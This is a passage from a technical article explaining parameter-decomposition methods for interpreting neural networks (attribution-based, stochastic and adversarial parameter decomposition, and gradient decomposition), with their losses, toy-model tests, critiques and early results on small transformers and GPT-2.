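The post listed several possible remedies, including methods that use information from more than one layer. The most radical was to decompose the weights, which "contain the entire functional structure of the model, because they are the model". The usual objection is that there are far more weights than activations. A commenter also objected that the same weights could be safe on one problem and unsafe on another, so knowing the weights is not enough without knowing what the inputs mean. APD partly avoids this second objection because it uses data to decide which weights matter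 when, but someone still has to work out what each piece is for.

Braun and colleagues also argued that parameter space has room for every kind of mechanism they wanted to find:

- The full parameter vector does everything the network does, and the zero vector does nothing. A mechanism should be somewhere in between.
- One vector can include weights from many neurons, attention heads and layers.
- Several mechanisms can share the same neurons, as they must if the network computes in superposition.
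- A mechanism can act on several dimensions at once. For example, some networks represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which is easier to understand as one two-dimensional object than as seven separate directions.

For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in parameter space implements this knowledge. When the network uses the fact, changing the weights along this vector changes the output, but on other inputs, removing the vector would have no effect.

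They also expected APD to limit feature splitting. Parameter components have to add up to the original weights, so two copies of the same weights would count twice in the sum. If a layer applies one linear map to every input, a transcoder can lower its loss by learning more, narrower latents, whereas APD's loss would be lowest with a single component that contains the whole map.

This suggested redefining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism specifically for things that are cats or cars.

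### Faithful, minimal and simple

APD looks for components P₁, …, P_C that are *faithful*, meaning they add up to the network's parameters θ*; *minimal*, meaning as few as possible are needed on any one input; and *simple*, meaning each uses as little of the network's machinery as possible. Without the simplicity requirement, a single component equal to θ* would perfectly satisfy the other two.

A component is a full vector with a value for every weight, and not just a selection of weights. A weight of 1 in the network could be 3 in one component and −2 in another. At each training step, APD does the following:

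1. It runs the original network on a batch of inputs and calculates the gradient of every output with respect to the parameters.
2. It estimates how much each component matters on each input. For a network with d outputs f₁, …, f_d, the attribution of component c is A_c(x) = √[(1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x)·P_c)²].
3. It keeps the components with the largest attributions. The researchers choose a number k, the average number of components per input, and APD keeps the k × B largest attributions in a batch of B inputs. An input that needs more components can therefore have them at the expense of one that needs fewer.
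4. It adds up the selected components for each input and runs the network again with only these as its parameters.
5. It adjusts the components to reduce the loss.

If s_c(x) is 1 for a selected component and 0 for the others, the total loss is L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity, where

L_faithfulness = Σᵢ (θ*ᵢ − Σ_c P_c,ᵢ)²,

L_minimality = D(f(x, θ*), f(x, Σ_c s_c(x) P_c)),

L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σₗ,ₘ |λ_c,ₗ,ₘ|ᵖ.

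The first term compares the sum of the components with the original, weight by weight. In the second, D measures the difference between the outputs of the two runs. Since k already fixes the number of components used, this term trains the chosen ones to reproduce the original model's output on their own. In the third, λ_c,ₗ,ₘ is the m-th singular value of component c's matrix in layer l. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. Rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly, but a penalty on the singular values, with p at most 1, pushes the small ones toward zero.

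Matching the output may not be enough, because different computations can produce the same output, as the end-to-end SAEs of 2024 had shown. In some experiments, the team therefore also made the second run match some of the original network's hidden activations. They did not decompose the biases and kept them always active.

### Why the shortest description

The second and third terms stand in for a single quantity, the number of bits it takes to describe which components a network uses on an input. If there are C components, naming one takes log₂C bits. Suppose that recording how strongly it acts takes α bits for each rank. The description then has a length of

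Σ over active components of (log₂C + α × total rank).

This formula gives a rule for when two rank-one pieces belong together. With 1,024 components and α = 10, naming a component takes 10 bits:

| Active on this input | Described as two components | Described as one component of rank two |
|---|---|---|
| Both pieces | 40 bits | 30 bits |
| Only one piece | 20 bits | 30 bits |

Merging the pieces saves 10 bits whenever both are active and adds 10 bits whenever only one is, so it saves bits overall if they occur together more often than apart. With α = 20, they would have to occur together more than twice as often as apart. At α = 0, everything merges into the original parameter vector, and if α is very large, every component has rank one.

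So α sets the resolution of the decomposition, and the principle of the shortest description doesn't determine it. In the interview with Sharkey, Filan similarly asked why the principle didn't determine how many components to use. Sharkey replied that one has to fix some quantities, such as the tolerated error, and that he expected a range of best trade-offs instead of a single optimum.

### Splitting the three-feature network

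The network with three features in two dimensions shows what these terms reward. Its weight matrix is

W = [1, −1/2, −1/2; 0, √3/2, −√3/2],

with a semicolon between the rows, and its output is ReLU(WᵀWx). As before, splitting W by columns gives one rank-one component per feature, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃. They add up to W, so the faithfulness loss is zero. Now let only feature 1 be present, so that the intact network's output is (1, 0, 0). The first output is the squared length of the first column, so its derivative along Z₁ is 2. ReLU has switched off the other two outputs, which therefore have no gradient, and neither Z₂ nor Z₃ affects the first output. The attribution of Z₁ is √(4/3) ≈ 1.15, and those of Z₂ and Z₃ are zero.

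With k = 1, APD keeps only Z₁. The second run also gives (1, 0, 0), so removing Z₂ and Z₃ does not change the output.

Other ways of splitting W are just as faithful but do worse on the other two requirements:

| Components | Number needed on features 1, 2 and 3 | Total rank needed |
|---|---|---|
| W as a whole | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Its two rows, one per hidden neuron | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Its three columns | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

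One kind of false solution passes a naive version of this test. Rotating the triangle of arrows by 90 degrees gives a matrix V with columns v₁, v₂ and v₃. These columns can be three components, with W − V as a fourth, so that the total is still W. The network doesn't contain the rotated arrows, but v₁ alone gives the right output on feature 1, because rotating the triangle doesn't change the angles between the arrows.

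Braun and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which a set of unrelated specialist networks produces all the outputs and one leftover component makes the components sum to the original network's parameters. To exclude it, they require that the unused components can be partly or completely removed, in any combination, without changing the output. The turned triangle fails this stricter test because, if we remove v₂ and v₃ but keep v₁ and the leftover, the output on feature 1 is (1, 0.37, 0).

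Testing every combination would take too long, so APD relies on attributions to detect such cases. They work here because, on feature 1, v₁ has an attribution of zero and the leftover has 1.15, so APD would select the leftover, whose output of (2, 0, 0) is wrong.

The approach also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in parameter space, a property the paper calls *parameter linearity*. Braun and colleagues had theoretical reasons to think that networks which compute in superposition have this property, at least approximately, but they considered it an empirical question for real models.

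### Tests on toy models

The team tested APD on networks small enough for them to say in advance what the components should be.

The first was the toy model of superposition, in two sizes. They compared each column of the trained weight matrix with the matching column of the most similar component:

| Network | Average similarity of direction | Average length relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
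| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The directions were almost perfect, but the components were 6% to 11% too short. The team suspected this shrinkage came from a conflict between matching the output and keeping the singular values small. Because the components still had to add up to the original weights, small amounts of each column ended up in components meant for other features. The output can shrink by more than the column does. The three-feature network uses W twice, so a first column at 90% of its proper length gives an output of 0.81 instead of 1.

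The second test used a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, which the team called *compressed computation*. The network received 100 numbers between −1 and 1, each nonzero only 1% of the time, and had to return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each. A fixed random matrix mapped the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A single MLP layer then had to compute the 100 ReLU functions with only 50 ReLU neurons, so each function had to use several neurons and share them with others.

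APD started with 130 components, because some die during training, as SAE latents do. It found a component for each of the 100 functions, and these components used much the same neurons as the original network. To check that they were separate, the team removed half of the components at random. The error barely rose on most inputs when they spared the components responsible for the current inputs, but rose a lot when they didn't. Some components also partly computed a second function, so removing them caused large errors when that function's input was present.

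In the third test, the team divided the 50 neurons between two layers, so that each function could span both. Starting with 200 components, APD again found components that each corresponded to a single function, now with weights in both layers. However, more components mixed two functions than in the single-layer network.

The APD team also wrote the weights of one network by hand, giving each of four functions ten neurons of its own. APD mostly separated the four functions, but the team picked the published result from many runs, and it still had some weights in the wrong components. This difficulty is a little worrying because no neuron in the network served two functions.

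In the interview with Filan, Sharkey also accepted the criticism that these experiments were more about representing features than computing with them. Sharkey suggested putting a rotation between the two halves of the superposition model. Every input would need the whole rotation, so the rotation should appear as a single component that is always active. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried a similar network in June 2025, with an identity matrix in the middle, they found it too difficult to decompose correctly with APD.

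### Does the compressed-computation model compute in superposition?

The second test depended on the network having 100 functions to find. A network that computed 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignored the others would have an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, on each input that is present. The trained network did better, which suggested that it was fitting extra functions into its 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues already suspected that the network depended less on inputs being rare than computation in superposition should, so they gave what it was doing a separate name.

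*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) gave a different explanation. Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, supervised the work behind it. If W_E is the random matrix that maps the inputs into the residual stream, the network without its MLP returns W_EᵀW_E x. This is close to x but not equal to it, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular. Their dot products are typically about 0.03. The MLP therefore has to produce

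ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E.

The researchers separated the two parts of this task and found that the network's advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared without it. The neurons also mostly used the directions that belong to M's 50 largest eigenvalues. So the advantage seems to have come from correcting an accidental mixture of the inputs, not from a clever way of sharing neurons between functions.

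A later version of the model does seem to compute in superposition. It has no residual connection, and so no M, and its training penalizes the fourth power of each error instead of the square, an idea from a comment by Bushnaq. If a network can either get one function right and another wrong, with errors of 0 and 1, or get both partly wrong, with errors of 0.75 each, the squares add up to 1 and 1.125, which favors ignoring one function, while the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, which favors sharing. Trained this way, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each. Its designers plan to use it to test parameter decomposition, which was the original model's purpose.

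The criticism concerns the network, not APD. The components still separated what the network does with one input from what it does with the others, and the ablation test still supports that. But the experiment no longer shows that APD can recover functions computed in superposition, because the original network probably didn't contain any. The two-layer model has the same kind of residual stream, so the same doubt applies. APD's cleanest success is therefore the toy model of superposition, which stores features but doesn't compute much with them.

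### Cost and sensitivity

Each APD component has as many parameters as the whole network, so 100 components take 100 times the memory. In the worst case, the number of components grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the network, so memory grows with the square of the number of parameters. A network with a million parameters could need a trillion numbers. The attributions also require one backward pass for each output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary.

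Braun and colleagues argued that the method's actual computational requirements could be much lower, because most components should have low rank or occupy only a few layers. They also pointed out that explaining a whole network with SAEs would require a dictionary at every layer and a way to find the connections between them. The comparison was speculative because nobody had used either method to explain a whole large model.

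The more immediate problem was getting the method to work. In its announcement, Apollo Research called the optimization "painfully brittle". Small changes to the weights of the three losses or a wrong value of k could ruin the result. For the smallest superposition model, the team used k = 0.211, which keeps 432 components in a batch of 2,048 inputs. They could search for such settings because they knew what the answer should look like, which they wouldn't know for a real language model.

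Compressed computation shows why k is hard to choose. On average, one of the 100 inputs is present at a time, but some batches contain more. With k = 1, those batches would push APD to put two functions into one component, so the team used k = 1.28. This allowed more components than most batches needed, and APD used the extra ones by spreading some functions over several components. This spreading also contributed to the shrinkage. When the team forced every component to have rank one in each layer, no component could hold two complete functions, and the spreading almost disappeared. In the announcement, they therefore planned to split networks into rank-one pieces first and group the pieces afterward.

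Another weakness was that gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, while the method needed to estimate the effect of removing a component completely. Sharkey gave the example of an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one word. A small change to its weights makes almost no difference, so the attribution is close to zero, but removing them could change the output a lot. The team wanted to replace attributions with something learned during training, which became causal importance in the next method.

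The simplicity penalty had a subtler flaw, which was that it adds up ranks layer by layer and so can penalize a computation more when it is spread over two layers than when it is in one. Braun and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on how a network is laid out, and speculated that a version of the local learning coefficient might work. That would have directly used the earlier theory of degeneracy, but they didn't try it in the paper.

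### Mechanisms and modules

Filan, who had led the clustering experiments of 2020 and 2021, asked Sharkey some questions in the interview about what the parts of a machine are. Sharkey talked about mechanisms and chunks, not modules, but described the aim in similar terms, as splitting the network into "objects that have as little to do with each other as possible".

Filan tested this idea by asking whether APD would treat a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one part, since both are in use whenever the car is moving. Sharkey answered that it depends on what one wants the car to do and which situations one looks at. If the goal is only to get from A to B, and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it has no effect. The engine and the brakes are easier to separate because a driver often doesn't need the brakes. Filan concluded that APD needs a wide variety of inputs, since it could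 otherwise merge distinct mechanisms, and Sharkey agreed.

The 2022 team based its idea of a module on how much elements interact, whereas APD's losses don't measure interaction and reward components for being needed on different inputs. Both ideas give the same division in a case Sharkey described, where a network is two separate networks "mushed into one", each for its own half of the data. If six components are split evenly between the halves, each input needs only three of them, but if the components cut across the halves, each input needs all six.

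The three-feature network has three clear mechanisms but no separate modules, because all three mechanisms use the same two hidden neurons. Modular addition may be the opposite case. The Local Interaction Basis was supposed to find a separate module there for each frequency, but Sharkey thought it possible that every mechanism in such a network is active on every input, in which case APD would return the whole network as one component. Sharkey was willing to accept this, on the grounds that such networks are unusual and are trained quite differently from language models.

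## Stochastic parameter decomposition, June 2025

Five months after APD, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published its replacement, *stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD). Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on it at Apollo Research, before the move to Goodfire. Goodfire's announcement, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, credits Apollo with much of the foundational work.

Like APD, SPD splits a network's parameters into parts that add up to the whole, only a few of which matter for any one input. It changes how to find them:

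| Problem in APD | Change in SPD |
|---|---|
| Every component takes as much memory as the whole network | Every piece is a rank-one part of a single matrix |
| Researchers must choose k, the average number of components per input | A small network learns which pieces each input needs |
| Gradients stand in for removal and can be misleading | Training really does remove pieces, partly or completely |
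| The simplicity penalty makes components too small | Nothing penalizes the size of a piece |

### The algorithm

SPD trains the pieces by repeating these steps:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of C rank-one matrices UᵢVᵢᵀ, called *subcomponents*. C can be larger than the matrix's rank, which leaves room for superposition. A rank-one piece of a 50 by 1,000 matrix takes 1,050 numbers to store instead of 50,000.
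2. It predicts a *causal importance* g for each subcomponent on each input. If a is the activation vector entering the matrix, Vᵢ·a measures how far a points along the direction that the subcomponent reads. A tiny network, usually with 16 hidden neurons, turns this number into a value of g from 0 to 1. At g = 0, removing the subcomponent should make no difference, and at g = 1, the network needs all of it.
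3. It draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, with every value equally likely.
4. It multiplies each subcomponent by the *mask* g + (1 − g)r, which always lies between g and 1.
5. It runs the network with these masked weights and compares the output with the original one.
6. It adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictors to keep the output the same while making the importances as small as possible.

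Goodfire compared this to Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without making it fall.

The total loss is L_faithfulness + β₁L_stochastic + β₂L_layerwise + β₃L_importance, where

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ (W − Σᵢ UᵢVᵢᵀ)², summed over every entry of every matrix,

L_stochastic = (1/S) Σₛ D(output with all matrices masked by draw s, original output),

L_layerwise = (1/LS) Σₗ Σₛ D(output with only matrix l masked by draw s, original output),

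L_importance = Σ gᵖ, summed over all subcomponents.

N is the number of parameters, L the number of matrices, and S the number of random draws. One draw per step turned out to be enough. D measures how much two outputs differ. The third term mostly repeats the second, but with less noise, because the rest of the network stays intact. Without the last term, the predictors could set every importance to 1, and nothing would be removed.

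The power p in the last term can be greater than 1, which would be a problem in a sparse autoencoder. With p = 2, an autoencoder could reduce its penalty from 1 to 0.5 by replacing one latent of size 1 with two identical latents of size 0.5. But splitting an important subcomponent in half doubles the penalty, because the network still needs both halves and each has an importance near 1.

The importance penalty also avoids APD's shrinkage. An importance of 0.95 means that shrinking the subcomponent by up to 5% has little effect, but it doesn't make the subcomponent smaller.

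Researchers still have to choose β₃, which sets how heavily training penalizes importance. Bushnaq and colleagues found that β₃ needs much less precise tuning than k. In an ideal case, with no noise and no interference from unused mechanisms, any value slightly above zero would work.

### Masking the three-feature network

In the network with three features in two dimensions, the column matrices Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ can serve as subcomponents. If only feature 1 is present, the correct importances are g = (1, 0, 0). Suppose the random draw is r = (0.3, 0.7, 0.2):

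| Subcomponent | g | r | Mask g + (1 − g)r | Column after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | w₁ |
| Z₂ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7w₂ |
| Z₃ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2w₃ |

The hidden activations are still w₁ = (1, 0). Multiplying them by the transpose of the masked matrix gives (1, −0.35, −0.1), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), the same output as before. Any other draw would give the same result, since shrinking Z₂ and Z₃ never affects the output for feature 1.

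If g₁ were 0 instead, the mask on Z₁ would be 0.3. The network uses W twice, so the first output would fall to 0.3² = 0.09. The squared error would average 8/15, or about 0.53, over all possible draws. Setting g₁ to 1 avoids this error and adds only β₃ to the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues set β₃ to 0.003 when they decomposed a similar network with five features.

### Why the combinations matter

A simpler test would remove all the unimportant pieces at once and check the output. The false solution from the discussion of APD consists of the rotated arrows v₁, v₂ and v₃ and a leftover W − V. It passes this test on feature 1 when only v₁ is kept.

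Suppose we keep v₁ but multiply the leftover by t. The first column becomes (1 − t)v₁ + tw₁, and the first output is its squared length, (1 − t)² + t². This equals the correct value of 1 only when the leftover is completely absent (t = 0) or completely present (t = 1). At t = 0.5 it is only 0.5, and a random mask almost always sets t somewhere between 0 and 1. To avoid the error, SPD would have to count some of the leftover as important, so the false solution would need at least two pieces where the true columns need one.

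Removing subcomponents in combination also matters when some are redundant. If either of two subcomponents can do the same job, removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary. Removing both changes the output, so at least one must count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the output can therefore stay the same when a causally important subcomponent is removed.

At first the team used an early version of the stochastic loss only to check decompositions they had already trained. Heimersheim suggested training on that loss.

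With 20 unimportant subcomponents, the chance that a random draw sets all their masks below 0.1 is 10⁻²⁰. When there are many unimportant subcomponents, SPD therefore almost never tests removing all of them at once, and a decomposition could fail in that case without anyone noticing.

SPD's test resembles one that Callum McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq proposed in 2022. They suggested setting some neurons to values unrelated to the current input and checking whether other neurons respond. Both tests use interventions instead of relying on correlations. SPD's test may have grown out of the earlier one, since Bushnaq worked on both, but the SPD paper doesn't cite the 2022 posts. It names singular learning theory as a partial inspiration and acknowledges Kaarel Hänni's help with the definition of causal importance.

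SPD also differs in important ways from the 2022 measure, which would give the number of bits that one group of neurons sends to another. SPD changes weights instead of activations, measures the effect only on the final output and uses the result to shape the pieces, so it doesn't show how much two pieces communicate.

However, SPD compares outputs on the same input, which helps in the case where the 2022 formula failed. In that case, B copies A, and C is 1 only when they differ, so C is normally 0. If A is 1 and we remove B's signal, C changes to 1. Comparing C before and after the removal would detect this.

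### Results on toy models

The first comparison with APD used the toy model of superposition. The table uses the same measures of direction and length as before, and 1 is a perfect match:

| Network | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, APD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

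SPD eliminated most of the shrinkage. For the smaller network, it started with 20 subcomponents; five learned one column each, and the other 15 became almost zero. The result was consistent across random seeds, and SPD needed less tuning than APD.

The next model, which had been too difficult for APD, had an identity matrix in the middle, all of which was needed for every input. In the smaller version, SPD found seven subcomponents, five for the columns of W and two that added up to the 2 by 2 identity matrix. In the larger version, it again found one subcomponent per column, and the number for the identity matrix equaled that matrix's rank. The column directions still matched perfectly in both versions, with lengths of 0.992 and 1.031.

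This supports the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. In the three-feature network, replacing the identity matrix with the maps w₁w₁ᵀ, w₂w₂ᵀ and w₃w₃ᵀ would violate faithfulness, because they add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix. Each map passes one feature through correctly, so an input would need one piece instead of two. Subtracting half the identity matrix would correct the total, but random masks on this correction would then change the output.

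The third test was compressed computation, the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. The team checked them by calculating each neuron's contribution to each function, which is how strongly the neuron reads the function's input multiplied by how strongly it affects the matching output. The subcomponents closely reproduced the network's contributions, had less shrinkage than APD's components, and didn't mix functions.

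APD had divided the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents that seemed to be active together on every input, which amounts to one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues considered SPD's result more accurate and attributed APD's to a poor choice of k.

But the correct answer wasn't known in advance, so this part of the experiment can only compare the two decompositions. SPD's answer also depends on β₃. When β₃ was too high, SPD too split the output matrix into about one piece per function. The importances then fell far below 1 and the output no longer matched well, which is a good reason to prefer the single component.

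The input matrix is also an easier test than it appears. The 100 inputs are represented as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which are almost certainly linearly independent, so a rank-one piece can respond to one input and not at all to the other 99. The network also probably doesn't compute in superposition, according to a later finding. For both reasons, the result is less impressive than one would expect from the number of functions.

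The last tests spread the neurons over several layers:

| Network | Functions | Neurons | Input matrices | Output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 100 | 25 + 25 | one component per function | one component of rank 50 |
| Three layers | 102 | 17 + 17 + 17 | one component per function | one component of rank 51 |

APD had made more errors than SPD when decomposing the two-layer network and had struggled with deeper networks. SPD could decompose both the two-layer network and deeper ones, although its results varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the neurons' contributions were also slightly too large, and the team didn't know why.

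Each subcomponent belongs to a single layer, so each component in this table is a group of subcomponents. The researchers could tell which ones belonged together because they knew what the network was supposed to compute.

Researchers won't know this for a language model, so "Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" suggests checking the parts they do understand. For example, they could insert an identity matrix into the model and see whether SPD finds it as a single high-rank component. The paper also raises the concern that a predictor that sees only Vᵢ·a might overestimate some importances, because whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what happens in later layers.

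### Small transformers, November 2025

Christensen and Smith extended SPD from these toy models to transformers. Of the two, only Smith, who had worked on sparse autoencoders, has a link to the earlier projects. In their paper, they thank Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey for frequent debate but cite none of the modularity work.

The importance predictors had processed each token separately. In the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", such a predictor can fail to distinguish the two occurrences of "bank", although the second matters more for understanding "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore gave the predictors a small attention layer so that they could use information from other positions. On texts of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from 9 steps per second to 6.

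"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" tested the method on a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs. Each input had 64 tokens, including a special marker that appeared twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker. Transformers solve this with an *induction head*, which takes two steps. In the first layer, attention adds information to the token after the first marker that it follows a marker. In the second layer, attention from the final marker uses this information to find that token and copy it.

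An attention head compares a query from one position with keys from others, and copies values from the positions that match. SPD recovered the expected two steps:

| Matrix | Subcomponents found | Where they are mainly active |
|---|---|---|
| Query, layer 1 | 1 | token after the first marker |
| Key, layer 1 | 1 | first marker |
| Value, layer 1 | 1 | first marker |
| Query, layer 2 | 1 | final marker |
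| Key, layer 2 | 1 | token after the first marker |
| Value, layer 2 | 11 | token after the first marker, about five at a time |

The last matrix probably needs more subcomponents because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens. The key in the first layer matches each token to the position after it. When Christensen and Smith removed the position information from the query, attention to the first marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

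The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001. Its attention patterns matched well in the second layer (divergence of 0.002) but not in the first (0.385). This is good evidence that SPD found the right circuit, but it also shows that a decomposed model can match the original's outputs without fully matching its internal behavior.

Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the large model's weights are unused, so training can build a new, smaller circuit in them that gives the right answers but reveals nothing about the original model. This often happened in the last layer.

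To prevent this, they added losses that mask a random selection of layers and keep the original weights in the others. A new circuit then can't rely on the other layers being masked too, and may conflict with their original weights. They also added a loss that sets every mask to exactly g, a case that random draws almost never reach.

The two sentences together needed 96 subcomponents. Of these, two in the first MLP layer were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original GPT-2 made the correct sport much less likely but had little effect on the other sentence or on 100 unrelated facts. The effect also went only one way, since the model could still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for golf's most famous athlete.

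Christensen and Smith took this as a sign that the first MLP layer may store these facts. The suppression experiment supports only the weaker claim that the directions matter for these facts. As the paper notes, one can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. For the Kobe Bryant sentence, they could switch off the entire MLP layer where editing worked best without destroying the fact. They couldn't run the same check on the first layer because switching it off breaks the model. Because the experiment used only two sentences, it also can't show what else these subcomponents do.

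### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which Chrisman and colleagues published in April 2025, instead decomposes gradients, so its directions in parameter space don't have to add up to the network's weights.

L3D works much like a sparse autoencoder for the gradients of differences between pairs of outputs. One learned matrix turns each gradient G into coefficients, L3D keeps the largest 10% of these across the batch, and a second matrix reconstructs an approximation Ĝ from them. The loss is the relative error ‖G − Ĝ‖/‖G‖.

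After the small superposition model, Chrisman and colleagues tried several harder cases:

| Network | Directions | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten inputs, with outputs that are weighted sums of them | 10 | 6.4% |
| Five inputs, each to be squared | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small language model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of MobileNet-v3-small, an image classifier | 100 | 23% |

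In the first case, each direction corresponded to one input, and the researchers could recover the weights of the sums from the directions fairly accurately (r² = 0.92). In the second case, keeping 10% of the coefficients allowed an average of only half a direction per input, which probably explains much of the error. Even so, each direction matched one of the five functions, and moving the parameters along it changed mainly that function's output.

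Many of the language model's directions had an obvious theme. One mattered most after "Once upon" and another after "Thank", where the next word is usually "you". But an error of 40% leaves much of each gradient unexplained, and the researchers judged each direction mostly by the examples on which it mattered most. The image model's directions were harder to interpret even though its error was lower, and about 40% of them were dead.

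L3D's gradients take little compute, since each needs only a single backward pass and no trial removals. But L3D has the same weakness as APD's attributions, because a gradient describes only the effects of tiny changes. Chrisman and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradients work so well. They suspected that this is because large networks have many more parameters than they need, which makes the loss landscape around them unusually smooth. They also left open whether the decomposition should include a circuit that every output depends on and that supports the more specialized circuits.

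## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a language model, 2026

SPD tests a decomposition by removing random amounts of the subcomponents with low causal importance. This was enough for toy models, but when Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and five colleagues tried it on language models, they found serious errors that random removal had missed. Their new method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD, because APD already stood for the 2025 method), searches for the removals that do the most damage. Their paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is dated April 2026. They released it online on May 5, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in October.

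### How random removal misses errors

Suppose that 100 parts of a network have a causal importance of zero on some input, but each still shifts the output by 0.01, half up and half down. The total shift is zero whether all the parts are present or all are absent. Under uniform random masks, each part contributes a random fraction of its shift, and the typical total is 0.01 × √(100/12), or about 0.03. An adversary who removes only the 50 parts that push down gets an error of 0.5. Random masks would almost never produce this case, because it is about 17 standard deviations from their average.

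Such errors matter because people who use a decomposition choose which parts to remove, rather than removing them at random. They might remove every part that deals with biology and expect the model to behave as before on other topics. They may also want to combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one text and another set does so for a second text, keeping both sets should still give the right output on each. This works only if the parts added for one text don't distort the output on the other.

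An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict, though. In a network that computes in superposition, every unused circuit adds a little noise, as the 100 parts do, and Bushnaq and colleagues still want to call these circuits unimportant. They count the damage as a real flaw rather than noise if the same mask causes it on many inputs. If each of the 100 parts pushes in the same direction on every input, removing the same 50 always causes an error of 0.5. If the directions are random for each input, a mask that causes an error of 0.5 on one input typically causes only about 0.05 on another.

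VPD therefore limits how closely the adversary can fit its masks to a single text. In tests, all the texts in a batch share the same random numbers r, which the adversary adjusts by gradient ascent to maximize the error. To reduce computation during training, each slot in the batch keeps its own values of r from one step to the next while the text in that slot changes, and the adversary updates them three times per step.

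### What VPD changes

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, its importances g and its masks g + (1 − g)r. The loss now has five terms:

L = ½ L_adversarial + ½ L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_Δ.

The first two terms use the KL divergence to measure how much the output changes when an adversary chooses r and when r is random. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from improving the worst case at the expense of the average case.

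In practice, the subcomponents never add up exactly to a weight matrix W, so VPD puts the remainder, Δ = W − Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ, into an extra *Δ-component*. This component can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation. To prevent this, VPD fixes its importance at zero, which allows the adversary to remove it, and penalizes its size through L_Δ.

L_frequency deals with a gap in the requirement that components be simple. A single rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs, and the team saw signs of this in some decompositions. A subcomponent would do one job when the activations pointed along its input direction and another when they pointed the opposite way. Let s be the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all N tokens in a batch. Then

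L_importance = (1/N) Σ s,

L_frequency = (1/N) Σ s log₂(1 + s),

with both sums running over all subcomponents.

Suppose a subcomponent does two jobs, each on four different tokens in the batch. It is important on eight tokens, so its s is 8. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job gives 4 + 4 = 8, which does not lower L_importance. But the frequency term, leaving out the factor 1/N, falls from 8 log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 to 2 × 4 log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6. If the network needed both halves on all eight tokens, splitting would double both terms.

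The team's theoretical motivation for the logarithm is that errors in a frequently used subcomponent add up over more tokens, so the subcomponent has to be described more precisely, which takes more bits. But they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

Training also *anneals* the power p, lowering it steadily from 2 to 0.4. With p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, and training is easier. With p = 0.4, the same importance adds about 0.4, so the loss comes closer to counting how many subcomponents are important at all.

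VPD also makes two smaller changes to how importances are handled. SPD had a tiny predictor for each subcomponent, while VPD uses one large transformer that receives the activations from every layer and every position in the text. VPD also fixes an error that let masks become negative. In SPD, too high a penalty on importance split one matrix into about one piece per function, and the fix largely prevents this.

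### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

The target was a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which the team had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and back, and decomposed the other 24, which contain about 28 million parameters. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end. On average, 205 of these were important on each token:

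| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Important per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which of them one keeps:

| Subcomponents kept (without Δ) | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
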